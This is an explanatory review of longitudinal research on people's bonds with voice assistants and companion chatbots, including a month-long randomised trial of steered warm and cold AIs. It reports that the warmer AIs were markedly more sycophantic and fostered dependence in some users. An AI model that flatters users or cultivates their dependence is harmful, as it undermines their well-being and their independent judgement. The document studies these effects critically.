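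The household studies provide good evidence that people use voice assistants routinely, but much weaker evidence that they trust them without noticing. The clearest example of routine use is the non-friend group in Germany, who kept giving commands but hardly ever greeted the assistant. Senette's participant took her medicine after all 270 of Alexa's reminders, whereas her caregiver's reminders had worked only an estimated half of the time or so. She relied heavily on Alexa, but she often answered the reminders aloud and seemed to enjoy them, so she was still noticing them. No one reported an incorrect reminder either, and following a correct one is sensible whether or not a person likes the voice.

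Part of the problem is that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and people can't easily report trust they have stopped thinking about. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 33 studies, of which 24 used only participants' own reports and two used only behaviour.

### Speakers with large language models

Amazon has rebuilt Alexa around generative AI as Alexa+. Hively (2026) reported in October, in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, that it is free for Amazon Prime members and runs on Echo speakers. The new systems can keep track of a conversation and word their own replies, which removes some faults that frustrated users of the old ones. People may therefore talk to them more, and the earlier finding that speakers fade into the background may not apply.

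No published study appears to have followed people using Alexa+ for months. Senette's study appeared in November 2026 but used the older Alexa. Studies of other home assistants that use language models have been short. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes a "long-term" test in which ten people used such an assistant on a laboratory computer. The test lasted 25 days, during which participants used the system for an average of about 46 minutes.

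In early figures from Fire TV, Amazon's television system, users talk nearly twice as much with Alexa+ as with its predecessor and choose its top result 40% more often, according to Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*. They may trust the new assistant more, or its suggestions may be better. The figures compare two products, so they can't show whether people's reliance on either one changes as they get used to it.

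Amazon's gradual release of Alexa+ gives researchers a chance to test whether better conversation changes how much people rely on a voice assistant, and whether that change lasts. *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (ケータイ Watch, 2026) reported that Alexa+ opened in Japan only on 29 October 2026, as an early-access version. Researchers could recruit households that still have the old Alexa, measure how often each person checks its answers, give a random half of the households the new version, and follow both groups for a year.

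## Do bonds with companion apps last and grow closer?

People usually install a companion app because they want company or are curious about an AI that offers it, so if closeness to an AI grows over months, that growth should be easiest to find among these users. Most of the research concerns two apps, Replika and Character.AI. Replika gives each user a single companion with a customisable avatar. Character.AI offers a huge range of characters, including friends, therapists, romantic partners and fictional figures.

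### Twelve weeks with Replika

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, interviewed 25 new Replika users over 12 weeks. Closeness formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, and self-disclosure played an important part. But people varied greatly in when they began to confide and in how the relationship developed afterwards.

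Relationships with Replika moved towards attachment because it could take part in many kinds of interaction and met people's deeper needs for social contact and self-reflection. Technical faults and unpredictable events held relationships back and could end them.

Mitsuku's users lost interest within three weeks. Replika's better conversation may not be the only reason its users responded differently, because they had chosen the chatbot themselves and Mitsuku's users had not.

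Marita Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), combines the 12-week study with two others. For the first, the researchers interviewed 18 people who already had an established relationship with Replika, so the sample excluded everyone who had tried the app and lost interest. The 12-week study largely avoided this problem by following new users.

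The thesis concludes that social penetration theory needs some changes to fit chatbots. The theory has to allow for one-way confiding, and it should divide trust into a practical part and an affective part, much like the distinction between cognitive and affective trust.

The third study examined self-disclosure more closely, using questionnaires to follow 28 new users for 12 weeks. Its sample overlapped with that of the interview study, so many of the users had probably taken part in both. It therefore adds detail to the interview findings but does not independently confirm them. People talked to Replika about everything from emotional problems to daily activities, and the range of topics could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of their conversations developed in at least four ways, depending on what users felt they gained or lost by confiding.

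Disclosure is hard to measure because some users experienced conversations about their day, or games of make-believe, as personal and intimate. A user who tells Replika less about her childhood and more about her lunch may be growing closer to it, but a researcher who counted only secrets would conclude the opposite.

### The same Replika users a year later

Twelve weeks is too short to show whether a bond lasts. In *Before and After Lockdown*, Lopez Torres (2023) interviewed 20 Replika users twice, in spring 2022 and about a year later. They had been using the app for an average of nine months at the first interview.

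Sixteen of the 20 people were still in the relationship at the second interview. All 16 talked to Replika less often, but half felt that the relationship was just as significant as before, while the other half felt it had become less so. For about eight people, then, a drop in messages did not mean that the relationship felt less significant.

People gave different reasons for talking to Replika less. One had started going out and dating after the pandemic lockdowns and no longer needed it. For others the novelty had worn off, and they had become more aware of what the AI couldn't do. The four who had left mainly blamed technical limitations and changes to the app, not a busier social life.

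Those changes make it hard to say how much of the decline was due to familiarity. In February 2023 Luka, which runs Replika, removed erotic role-play, which had been important to many users in romantic relationships with their companions. Around the same time it offered a more capable language model. Most of the participants who tried the new model were unenthusiastic, because their companion's warm manner had become matter-of-fact. They had grown attached to a particular personality, and the more capable model was a poor replacement for it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users even rated their relationship with Replika as closer than one with a close friend.

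Some participants trusted their companions because they were not human. One said they would choose the AI over people, who were "not genuine enough." Others were glad that Replika forgot what they had told it, because they could confide in it without awkwardness later. This kind of trust can deepen without the user coming to see the AI as more human.

Lopez Torres recruited her participants from Reddit communities where people discuss their AI companions, and she required at least three months of regular use. Her finding that 16 of 20 continued is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical new user stays.

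### A year with Character.AI

The largest study of whether these relationships last, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. About 12 months later, 439 of them completed a second survey. Of these, 331 were still using the chatbots and 108 had stopped.

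The researchers measured three kinds of engagement. Interaction intensity combined daily time spent with the chatbots and answers to questions about feelings and habits, such as whether the chatbots were part of people's routines and whether people would be sorry to lose them. Companionship use was how much people used the chatbots for company. Self-disclosure was how comfortable people felt telling the chatbots personal things.

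The table shows how well each kind of engagement in the first survey predicted the same kind a year later, with the other two held constant.

| Kind of engagement | All 439 who returned | The 331 still using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Companionship use | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The figure of 0.43 means that someone whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation above average in the first survey was likely to be 0.43 standard deviations above average in the second. The self-disclosure figures work the same way. The companionship figures compare people who had named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots with everyone else, so they don't show that companionship lasted better than intensity.

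The figures in the first column are lower partly because the researchers gave a score of zero for all three kinds of engagement to each of the 108 people who had stopped, even if that person had confided a great deal a year earlier.

These coefficients show that heavy users tended to remain relatively heavy users, not that people became more engaged. Suppose three people talk to a chatbot for 120, 60 and 20 minutes a day, and a year later for 60, 30 and 10. Persistence is as strong as it could be, because the heaviest user is still the heaviest and the lightest is still the lightest, even though all three have halved their use. The coefficient would be the same if they had all doubled it.

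On a seven-point scale, participants' average agreement that chatbots were part of their daily routine fell from 4.45 to 3.93, and their agreement that they would be sorry to lose the chatbots fell from 4.97 to 4.46. They felt almost as comfortable being personal with the chatbots as before (5.05 and 4.93). These averages could have fallen even if nobody had changed, because the first ones include all 1,182 participants, the second include only people who returned, and heavier users were less likely to return.

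Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one kind of engagement led to another. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (0.32) and felt more comfortable confiding in them (0.28). But people who were more comfortable confiding in the chatbots at the start did not use them significantly more intensively (−0.03) or more for companionship (0.08) a year later.

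This last result fits poorly with social penetration theory, but it may be due more to timing. Half of the participants had been using Character.AI for more than a year at the first survey, and confiding may have had most of its effect by then. Skjuve and colleagues, who found that disclosure mattered, followed people from near the start of their use. Among those still using the chatbots, initial comfort with confiding did predict later companionship use on one of the study's two measures (0.17).

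In each survey, the 331 continuing users also described their relationship with the chatbot in a few keywords. The share describing it as a "supportive companion" rose slightly, from 40.2% to 42.3%, while the share describing it as a tool, assistant or system fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. Few described it as a romantic or intimate partner in either survey (3.3%, then 3.6%).

The change is larger on a broader count that includes anyone whose keywords suggested companionship use. That number rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66% of continuing users. Some of the increase may come from fuller answers, since 180 people described several kinds of use in the second survey, compared with 153 in the first. On either count, the people who stayed described the chatbots in somewhat warmer terms in the second survey, which is modest evidence that their bonds deepened.

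### How departures can look like deepening

That evidence covers only 28% of the people who took the first survey. Another 9% had stopped using the chatbots, and nobody knows what happened to the remaining 63% (743 people). The share of original users who continued could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if all 743 gave up Character.AI, to 91%, if none did.

Bonds with AI can look stronger over time just because weakly attached users leave, an error known as survivorship bias. The table shows average closeness on a seven-point scale in two invented cases, which use the real counts of 439 people who returned and 331 who were still users.

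| Invented case | All 439 at the start | All 439 a year later | The 331 remaining users at the start | The 331 remaining users a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's closeness changes | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Half grow closer and half drift away | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In the first case, the 108 people who later leave start with a closeness score of 3.5, and everyone else starts at 5. Average closeness appears to rise from 4.6 to 5.0 only if a researcher compares the remaining users with everyone at the start, rather than with those same users' earlier answers.

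In the second case, even comparing people with their own earlier answers isn't enough. Suppose everyone starts with a closeness score of 4. Over the year, 220 people grow closer by one point and 219 grow more distant by one point, so the average stays at about 4. Then 108 of those who grew more distant stop using the app. The remaining users are 220 people at 5 and 111 at 3, with an average of 4.3. Their answers are all truthful, but the group appears to have grown closer only because many of those who grew more distant are missing.

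This could explain the warmer descriptions from Zhang and colleagues' continuing users. The study's main analyses reduce the problem by including the 108 people who had stopped, but they score those people as zero, which is a crude measure of how someone feels about a chatbot they used to talk to every day.

Most of the people who never returned to the survey had stopped using Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. To adjust for their absence, Zhang and colleagues used a method called Heckman correction. They first estimated how likely each of the 1,182 people was to return, based on characteristics such as age, well-being and how intensively they used chatbots. They also used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. Because this number strongly predicted who would return but has no obvious connection with how someone feels about an AI character, it helps to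 separate the two.

They then estimated later engagement while allowing for unmeasured reasons why only some people returned. Returners seemed somewhat more engaged than otherwise similar people who did not (an estimated correlation of about 0.3 between unmeasured influences on returning and on engagement). The correction relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove every bias.

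People whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher at the start had about 37% lower odds of returning to the survey. Among those who returned, the same difference went with nearly twice the odds of still using the chatbots. The study therefore probably lost some participants with the strongest bonds as well as many with weak ones, so those who remained were not necessarily the most attached.

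### In-person contact and well-being

A bond can last without being good for the person. In the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people face to face (coefficient −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links with companionship use and self-disclosure were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with AI displaces time with people.

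The association with well-being through in-person contact is small. Multiplying the link between chatbot use and in-person contact (−0.17) by the link between contact and well-being (0.14) gives about −0.02. Chatbot use that is one standard deviation more intense therefore predicts well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this indirect link. Engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

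The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use. Chatbots may have drawn people away from their friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to chatbots. A 21-day randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant overall effect on people's social health.

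### Can a new chatbot replace an old companion?

Most participants in the Character.AI study had used the app for months before the first survey, so the study did not cover the start of their relationships. Hwang and colleagues studied how 110 Replika or Character.AI users got to know a new chatbot. Participants rated their own companion, then talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed it to be an AI companion, listen and keep its replies short, but gave it no name or personality. From the second week, it could draw on the earlier conversations.

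The table shows how far the new chatbot's ratings fell short of those for people's own companions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What people rated | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
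| Distress if they had to stop using it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

After the first chat, people found the new chatbot almost as human-like as their own companion. The gap grew sharply in the second week and then shrank. In the first week, people probably carried over expectations from their existing companion, since those who saw their companion as more human-like also saw the new chatbot that way. In the second week, they may have noticed that the new chatbot was rather bland.

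Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's views of the new chatbot converged with their views of their own companions. Their conclusion rests partly on the difference in anthropomorphism, which was statistically significant in the second week but not in the third or fourth. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that the views were the same, because the study may have been too small to measure the difference precisely.

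In the fourth week, the gap was 0.27 points with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with any gap from about zero to 0.56 points. The upper end of that range is most of the gap in the second week. To show that the two ratings were practically the same, the researchers would have had to set a limit for a negligible difference in advance, say 0.3 points, and show that the whole range fell within it. Here the range extends beyond 0.3 points. The difference was not significant in the first week either, so treating a nonsignificant difference as convergence would mean that people's views had converged after a single chat.

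The researchers also fitted a curve to the ratings and used it to predict when each gap would close. For anthropomorphism, the new chatbot's rating minus the companion's rating at time point *t* was:

difference = 1.381 − 1.140*t* + 0.162*t*²

This curve summarises a dip and a partial recovery, but it is not a reliable forecast because a curve of this shape rises ever more steeply after it turns. It reaches zero at a time point of about 5.5, and Hwang and colleagues predict that most of the gaps would close after two to four more chats. But the same equation gives a difference of 6.2 at the tenth time point, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, where the largest difference is 6.

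Some of the recovery may have come from people dropping out, because those who were less engaged with the new chatbot were more likely to leave. The chatbot's average anthropomorphism rating was 3.82 among the 95 people who took part in the second week and 4.16 among the 84 who took part in the fourth. If the 11 people who left had all given it a 2 in the second week, the other 84 would already have averaged 4.06, and the dropouts would account for most of the apparent rise. The study's statistical models should reduce this error but can't remove it.

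The clearest sign of deepening is that people became more willing to confide in the new chatbot. The gap in depth of disclosure between it and their own companion shrank from about one point to half a point. However, they still felt a much less intense relationship with the new chatbot and expected much less distress at losing it. Four chats apparently led people to confide more deeply without making the chatbot hard to replace. All participants were experienced users of companion apps, so newcomers might take longer.

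### Individual paths

These averages can hide very different experiences. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, studied people one at a time. Eleven people had access to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot on WhatsApp, and the thesis examined whether a friendship developed within two months. It presents three of the cases in detail.

The study combined frequent ratings with people's own accounts and looked for phases that recurred within each person's data. It found an "enormous variety of experiences", with no single course that everyone followed. Eleven cases can't show how common each path is, but they show why researchers should be careful with a flat average.

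Recurring phases are also a problem for theories in which a relationship moves through stages in a fixed order. Suppose a woman feels close to a chatbot whenever her partner is working abroad and hardly thinks about it when he is home. A researcher who surveyed her twice, a year apart, could conclude that she had grown closer to the chatbot if her partner was home only for the first survey, or that she had lost interest if he was home only for the second. Only frequent measurements would show that she had gone back and forth all year.

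## What happened when people were assigned a warmer or colder AI for a month?

People who use companion apps choose them, and often choose the companion's personality too, so their bonds may depend as much on what they were looking for as on how the AI behaves. Kirk and colleagues removed that choice by randomly assigning 2,028 British adults to AIs that ranged from cold to warm, and asked them to talk to their AI every weekday for four weeks. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues had already argued in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people's dealings with AI were shifting from one-off exchanges to lasting social relationships. The trial tested how an AI's warmth affects the first month of such a relationship. Over the month, people came to enjoy the warm AIs less but grew sadder about parting from them.

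### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an activity, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone who has smoked for twenty years may enjoy cigarettes less than before and find it much harder to go without them. Dependence can develop when wanting persists or grows while liking declines. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's responses to AI.

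After every conversation, participants rated their AI from 0 to 100 on several scales. Two of these, "dislike" to "like" and "boring" to "engaging", measured liking. The main measure of wanting was how far people agreed, in a questionnaire each Friday, with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this separation distress. At the end of the month, they also asked how likely people were to turn to AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in future, and gave everyone the chance to say goodbye to their AI.

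Sadness isn't quite the same as wanting, since someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting another. But people who reported more separation distress also expected to seek more AI companionship (a coefficient of 0.52), so the distress question probably measures some wanting too. Part of that link may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

### How to make one AI warmer or colder

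All participants talked to versions of the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, which the technology company Meta had released with its internal workings open to anyone. Kirk and colleagues altered its manner with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a particular direction. In this trial they added it at layer 31:

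new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how much the model's behavior changes. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it more detached and functional, and a λ of zero leaves its usual behavior unchanged.

To find the right vector, the researchers had other language models write thousands of example exchanges, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then left Llama itself unchanged and adjusted only the vector, to make this quantity as large as possible:

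log(probability of the warm reply with the vector ÷ without it) − log(probability of the cold reply with the vector ÷ without it)

If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the quantity is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.4. If the vector changes neither probability, the quantity is zero. In a random half of the training steps, the researchers subtracted the vector and aimed for the opposite result, so that one vector could make the model either warmer or colder.

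Instructing the model to be friendly or businesslike would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a less sociable style halfway through a conversation, models that had only written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered Llama moved by less than a quarter of a point. But that test used stronger steering than the trial did, so participants with a mildly steered AI may have been able to change its manner somewhat.

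A preliminary study with 297 people helped the researchers choose five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Within this range the model stayed coherent, and its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. But across a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to 1.5, its average score for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, rose from 37% to 89%. The warm AIs in the trial were therefore also more flattering than the cold ones, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be due to agreement.

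### Twenty conversations

Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation and an AI with or without memory. Half talked about their emotional and personal lives, choosing from 25 topics such as health, careers and relationships. The other half discussed British politics with an AI that argued for one side of each issue. Within each group, half had an AI that was given summaries of their earlier conversations and told to use them, while the rest had an AI that started afresh each day. Together with the five levels of warmth, this made 20 combinations.

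The conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one, 1,820 (91%) were still taking part at the end, and dropout did not differ detectably between the groups, so it can't explain much of what changed in this trial. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, only 37% returned. But the researchers in this trial kept people taking part by scheduling the conversations and paying for them, which gave even bored participants a reason to continue.

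In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes with the same range of AIs. About five weeks later, 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey. Comparing the two studies gives some idea of what repeated conversations add beyond a single one.

### People enjoyed the warm AIs less over time

In the first conversation, people rated the warm AIs about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points. Across the weekday sessions, ratings of the warm AIs trended down by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones trended up by 0.19. Over the 19 intervals between sessions, these trends would narrow the gap by 19 × (0.17 + 0.19), or about 7 points, consistent with the drop from 11 to 4.

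In the simple growth model, this corresponds to a *d* of about −0.36 points per session for a warm AI compared with a cold one, so the effect of human-likeness on enjoyment faded. General boredom with chatbots would not produce this result, because people found the cold AIs more engaging over time.

Ratings of helpfulness did not diverge in this way. If people had become less keen on the warm AIs because the advice disappointed them, those ratings should have fallen too. The pattern better fits habituation, in which people got used to the warmth but found the AI about as useful as before. Helpfulness ratings are a rough measure, though, since most of these conversations had no right answer.

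The improvement in people's mood also faded. Participants reported how they felt just before and just after each conversation. On average, the warm AIs left them about 3 points more positive than the cold ones did. With the warm AIs, people's mood after a conversation declined by 0.12 points per session, or a little over 2 points across the month. With the cold AIs, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero.

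Personal conversations lost their appeal faster than political ones. People found them more engaging at the start, but their ratings then fell more steeply.

### They felt less understood but more willing to confide

Each Friday, participants also rated how connected they felt to the AI, whether it seemed aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and whether it really understood them. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into a measure of perceived understanding. It fell by about 1.7 points a week across the trial, whereas between people it should grow as a relationship deepens. The warmer the AI was, the faster it fell, with an estimated difference of about one point a week between the warmest and coldest settings.

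But people who talked about their personal lives became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, relative to people who talked about politics. The gap between the two groups grew from about 4 points after the first week to 9 after the fourth. Social penetration theory predicts that disclosure and closeness feed each other, so it is odd that disclosure grew while closeness shrank. People may have confided more because they had learned that nothing bad happened when they did, rather than because they felt the AI knew them better. Some Replika users gave a similar reason for trusting it.

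The gap in what the researchers call reliance also widened, from about 7 points to 10. Their measure combines two statements, one about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. The researchers didn't check whether the advice was good, so the trial can't show whether people relied on the AI more wisely or less wisely.

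### They grew sadder about parting

Separation distress grew over the month, and grew more among people with warm AIs. This is the trial's main evidence that wanting increased as liking declined, but most of the rise came in the final week. Each Friday, a questionnaire asked people whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. In the first three weeks they knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but in the fourth the study was ending, and some people may have reported more sadness for that reason alone.

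Because the researchers assigned warmth at random, a larger final rise in distress with the warm AIs would still be an effect of warmth. It would mean that warmth makes an ending harder, but not necessarily that attachment grew week by week. To separate the two, researchers could tell a random half of participants in week three that the conversations will continue for another month. If distress rises as much in that half as in the other, attachment is probably growing. With only four weekly measurements, the trial also can't show whether distress would have kept rising or levelled off.

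The other measures of wanting don't depend on the trend in the Friday questionnaire. At the end of the month, people who talked to a warm AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than those who talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this rating by about 7 points. Neither treatment had a detectable effect among people who had only one session.

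That comparison suggests that demand for AI companionship builds with repetition, but it has two weaknesses. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so those who signed up for a month of conversations may have differed from those who signed up for one. Also, participants in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, whereas those in the single-session study answered four weeks after theirs. A single warm conversation may have raised people's interest for a few days, which the follow-up would have missed.

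There is also evidence from how people behaved when the study ended. After the last survey, the researchers announced that the servers would shut down, and let people either finish immediately or have a farewell conversation. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. About 44% did it, compared with 28% in the single-session study. The people who stayed had reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (66 points against 36).

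Some of these farewells were probably just politeness, since most people will thank a shop assistant they've just met. The 28% who said goodbye after one session give a rough idea of how many. The rest could reflect attachment to the AI, but people may also want to mark the end of a month-long project.

Warmth had a less clear effect on goodbyes. People were most likely to say goodbye to a moderately warm AI, but they also said it unusually often to the coldest one, and on average the warm and cold AIs did not differ significantly. Kirk and colleagues suspect people were curious how such a businesslike AI would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

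None of these measures shows anyone seeking out the AI of their own accord, so researchers also need to study people who use a chatbot by choice. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that negative posts on a Reddit community for Character.AI users spiked whenever the service went down, and some people described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post about an outage are presumably among the most attached, so the posts can't show how common such distress is. But they do suggest that people report distress at losing an AI even when no questionnaire asks about it.

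### Four kinds of user

Average liking can fall while average wanting rises, even if these changes happen in different people. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, then grouped people by the direction of each trend.

| Researchers' name for the profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rises | Rises | 44.8% |
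| Decoupled dependency | Falls | Rises | 23.4% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falls | Falls | 19.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | Rises | Falls | 12.7% |

Nearly a quarter of people wanted the AI more while liking it less. The largest group both liked it more and wanted it more. Liking and wanting tended to rise together. Wanting, meaning sadness about parting from the AI, rose for 78% of the people whose liking rose and for 55% of those whose liking fell.

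The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking slipped by half a point over the month counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious. If the end of the study made people sad, the final-week jump in distress would also have tilted their trends upwards and moved some of them from "disengagement" into "dependency".

The comparison between AIs is more informative than the overall share, because the end of the study came for everyone. To express it, the researchers borrowed a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one extra person to suffer a bad outcome:

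number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the treatment − risk without it)

The trial estimated that the number needed to harm was 20 for a warm AI compared with a cold one, meaning one additional person showed the dependency profile for every 20 people assigned a warm AI. That would be the result if, for example, 26% of people with a warm AI and 21% of people with a cold one showed the profile. For talking about personal matters instead of politics, the number was 28. It was 12 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. This combination is the closest to how people use a companion app, and it raised the share of people with the profile by about 8 percentage points.

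These risks are small for any one person, but across millions of users they would affect a great many people if the profile really is a step towards dependence. The trial can't establish that it is. People with this profile reported slightly more sadness and slightly less enjoyment over four weeks, which is much milder than being unable to cut down or giving up friends for a chatbot, so "harm" is too strong a word here. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots reached a similar conclusion. The reviewers concluded that the bonds could matter a great deal to people, but that the evidence did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

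### Moderate warmth had the largest effects

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5 and declined at 1, the warmest setting. If warmth made people attached in the way a drug does, the warmest AI should have had the largest effect.

Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. The most relationship-seeking version showed a lot of emotion and could claim experiences that no machine has had. Such claims may remind people that they are talking to a machine. Poor writing is a less likely explanation, because people in the preliminary study did not find this version's replies much less coherent or clear.

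People thus seem somewhat resistant to an AI that is too relationship-seeking. Unfortunately, commercial models usually aren't that extreme. The researchers had another AI score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The recent models clustered at a warmth equivalent to a λ of about 0.3, and the closest of the trial's five settings was the one with the strongest effects. The scores came from one reply to each of 100 prompts, so they reflect how a model first responds to a user better than how it behaves after weeks with the same user.

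### Memory made little difference

Giving the AI memory of earlier conversations mostly didn't slow the decline in enjoyment or strengthen the bond, even though users of earlier chatbots often complained that the chatbot forgot what they had told it. Participants clearly noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose AI had memory gave an average of 84 out of 100, against 33 for those whose AI did not. Memory improved a few ratings of the relationship over time and made the AI seem about 3 points more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including well-being.

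One reason may be that people mistake a warm manner for memory. They rated the warm AIs about 9 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when the AI remembered nothing. An AI that asks "How have you been feeling?" may seem to know someone even if it has no record of earlier conversations. Another possibility is that memory becomes more valuable after a month, once there is more to remember.

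### A friend, a tool or a conscious being?

Each week, participants placed their AI on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". A warmer AI moved ratings about 14 points towards "friend", one of the largest effects of warmth, though the average participant still placed the AI nearer to "tool". Unlike enjoyment and distress, these ratings didn't change significantly after the first weekly questionnaire, so people apparently formed their view within the first five conversations. A month is too short to show how long that view lasts, and year-long panels are a better way to find out.

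People's beliefs about AI in general also shifted. At the end of the month, those who had talked to a warm AI rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also scored 5 points higher on a set of questions about whether AI really is conscious, has feelings and can experience pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious and can't experience pleasure or pain.

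The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so the answers can't show how any one person's beliefs changed. But the researchers assigned the AIs at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the warm AIs influenced beliefs. The single-session study found no such effect roughly five weeks after the conversation. Changing what someone believes about AI in general may take repeated conversations, or the effect of a single conversation may have worn off by then.

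Over the month, people with a warm AI came to find it less engaging and felt less understood by it. But they didn't start to regard it as a mere tool, and they ended the month more open than people with a colder AI to the idea that AI has an inner life. The last two findings make it harder to say that people decided the warmth was fake as they got used to it.

### A month of conversations did not improve well-being

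Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the trial. The warm AIs had no discernible effect compared with the cold ones, so the trial found no benefit that might have justified growing attached to them. The estimated difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (plausible range −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). The trial was large enough that anything more than a small benefit or harm over the month is unlikely.

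People who discussed their personal lives for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.09 standard deviations). Compared with people who had one session, the personal group was no different, while the political group was better off by 0.16 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. Their conclusion depends on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty. It's also hard to see why discussing political topics such as NHS reform with an AI would improve emotional health.

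Everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. In a 28-day study of 12,365 people, half held personal conversations with chatbots while the others went about their normal lives. Fortune (2026) reported that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group, and spent less time with friends and family. The two results are compatible because a warm and a cold AI could take up the same amount of a person's time.

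### Who responded most strongly

A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the year before the trial, and 4% did so daily. Most of that third used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, while only 5% used products designed for companionship.

People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress during the trial than those who rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interest in future AI companionship. Religious people and members of ethnic minorities also gave higher ratings on several measures, and people who had welcomed the idea of a warm AI from the start gave some of the highest. People with poorer social health found the AI slightly less engaging than others did, but were more interested in seeking AI companionship later.

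These figures show how high people's ratings were, not how fast they rose, so they don't show that heavy users became attached more quickly. Some groups may also tend to give higher ratings on any scale. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups were especially sensitive to the combination of a warm AI and personal topics, and none were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Those who responded more strongly seem to have done so to AI in general.

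### Why first impressions are a poor guide for training

Developers refine their models partly by asking people which replies they prefer, usually within a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues argue that this favours warm models for the wrong reasons. In the first session, people rated the warm AIs 11 points more engaging, and a developer who trained on those ratings would make the model warmer. The developer would not find out that almost two-thirds of that advantage disappears within 20 conversations, or that people meanwhile grow sadder about parting from the AI and are no happier overall.

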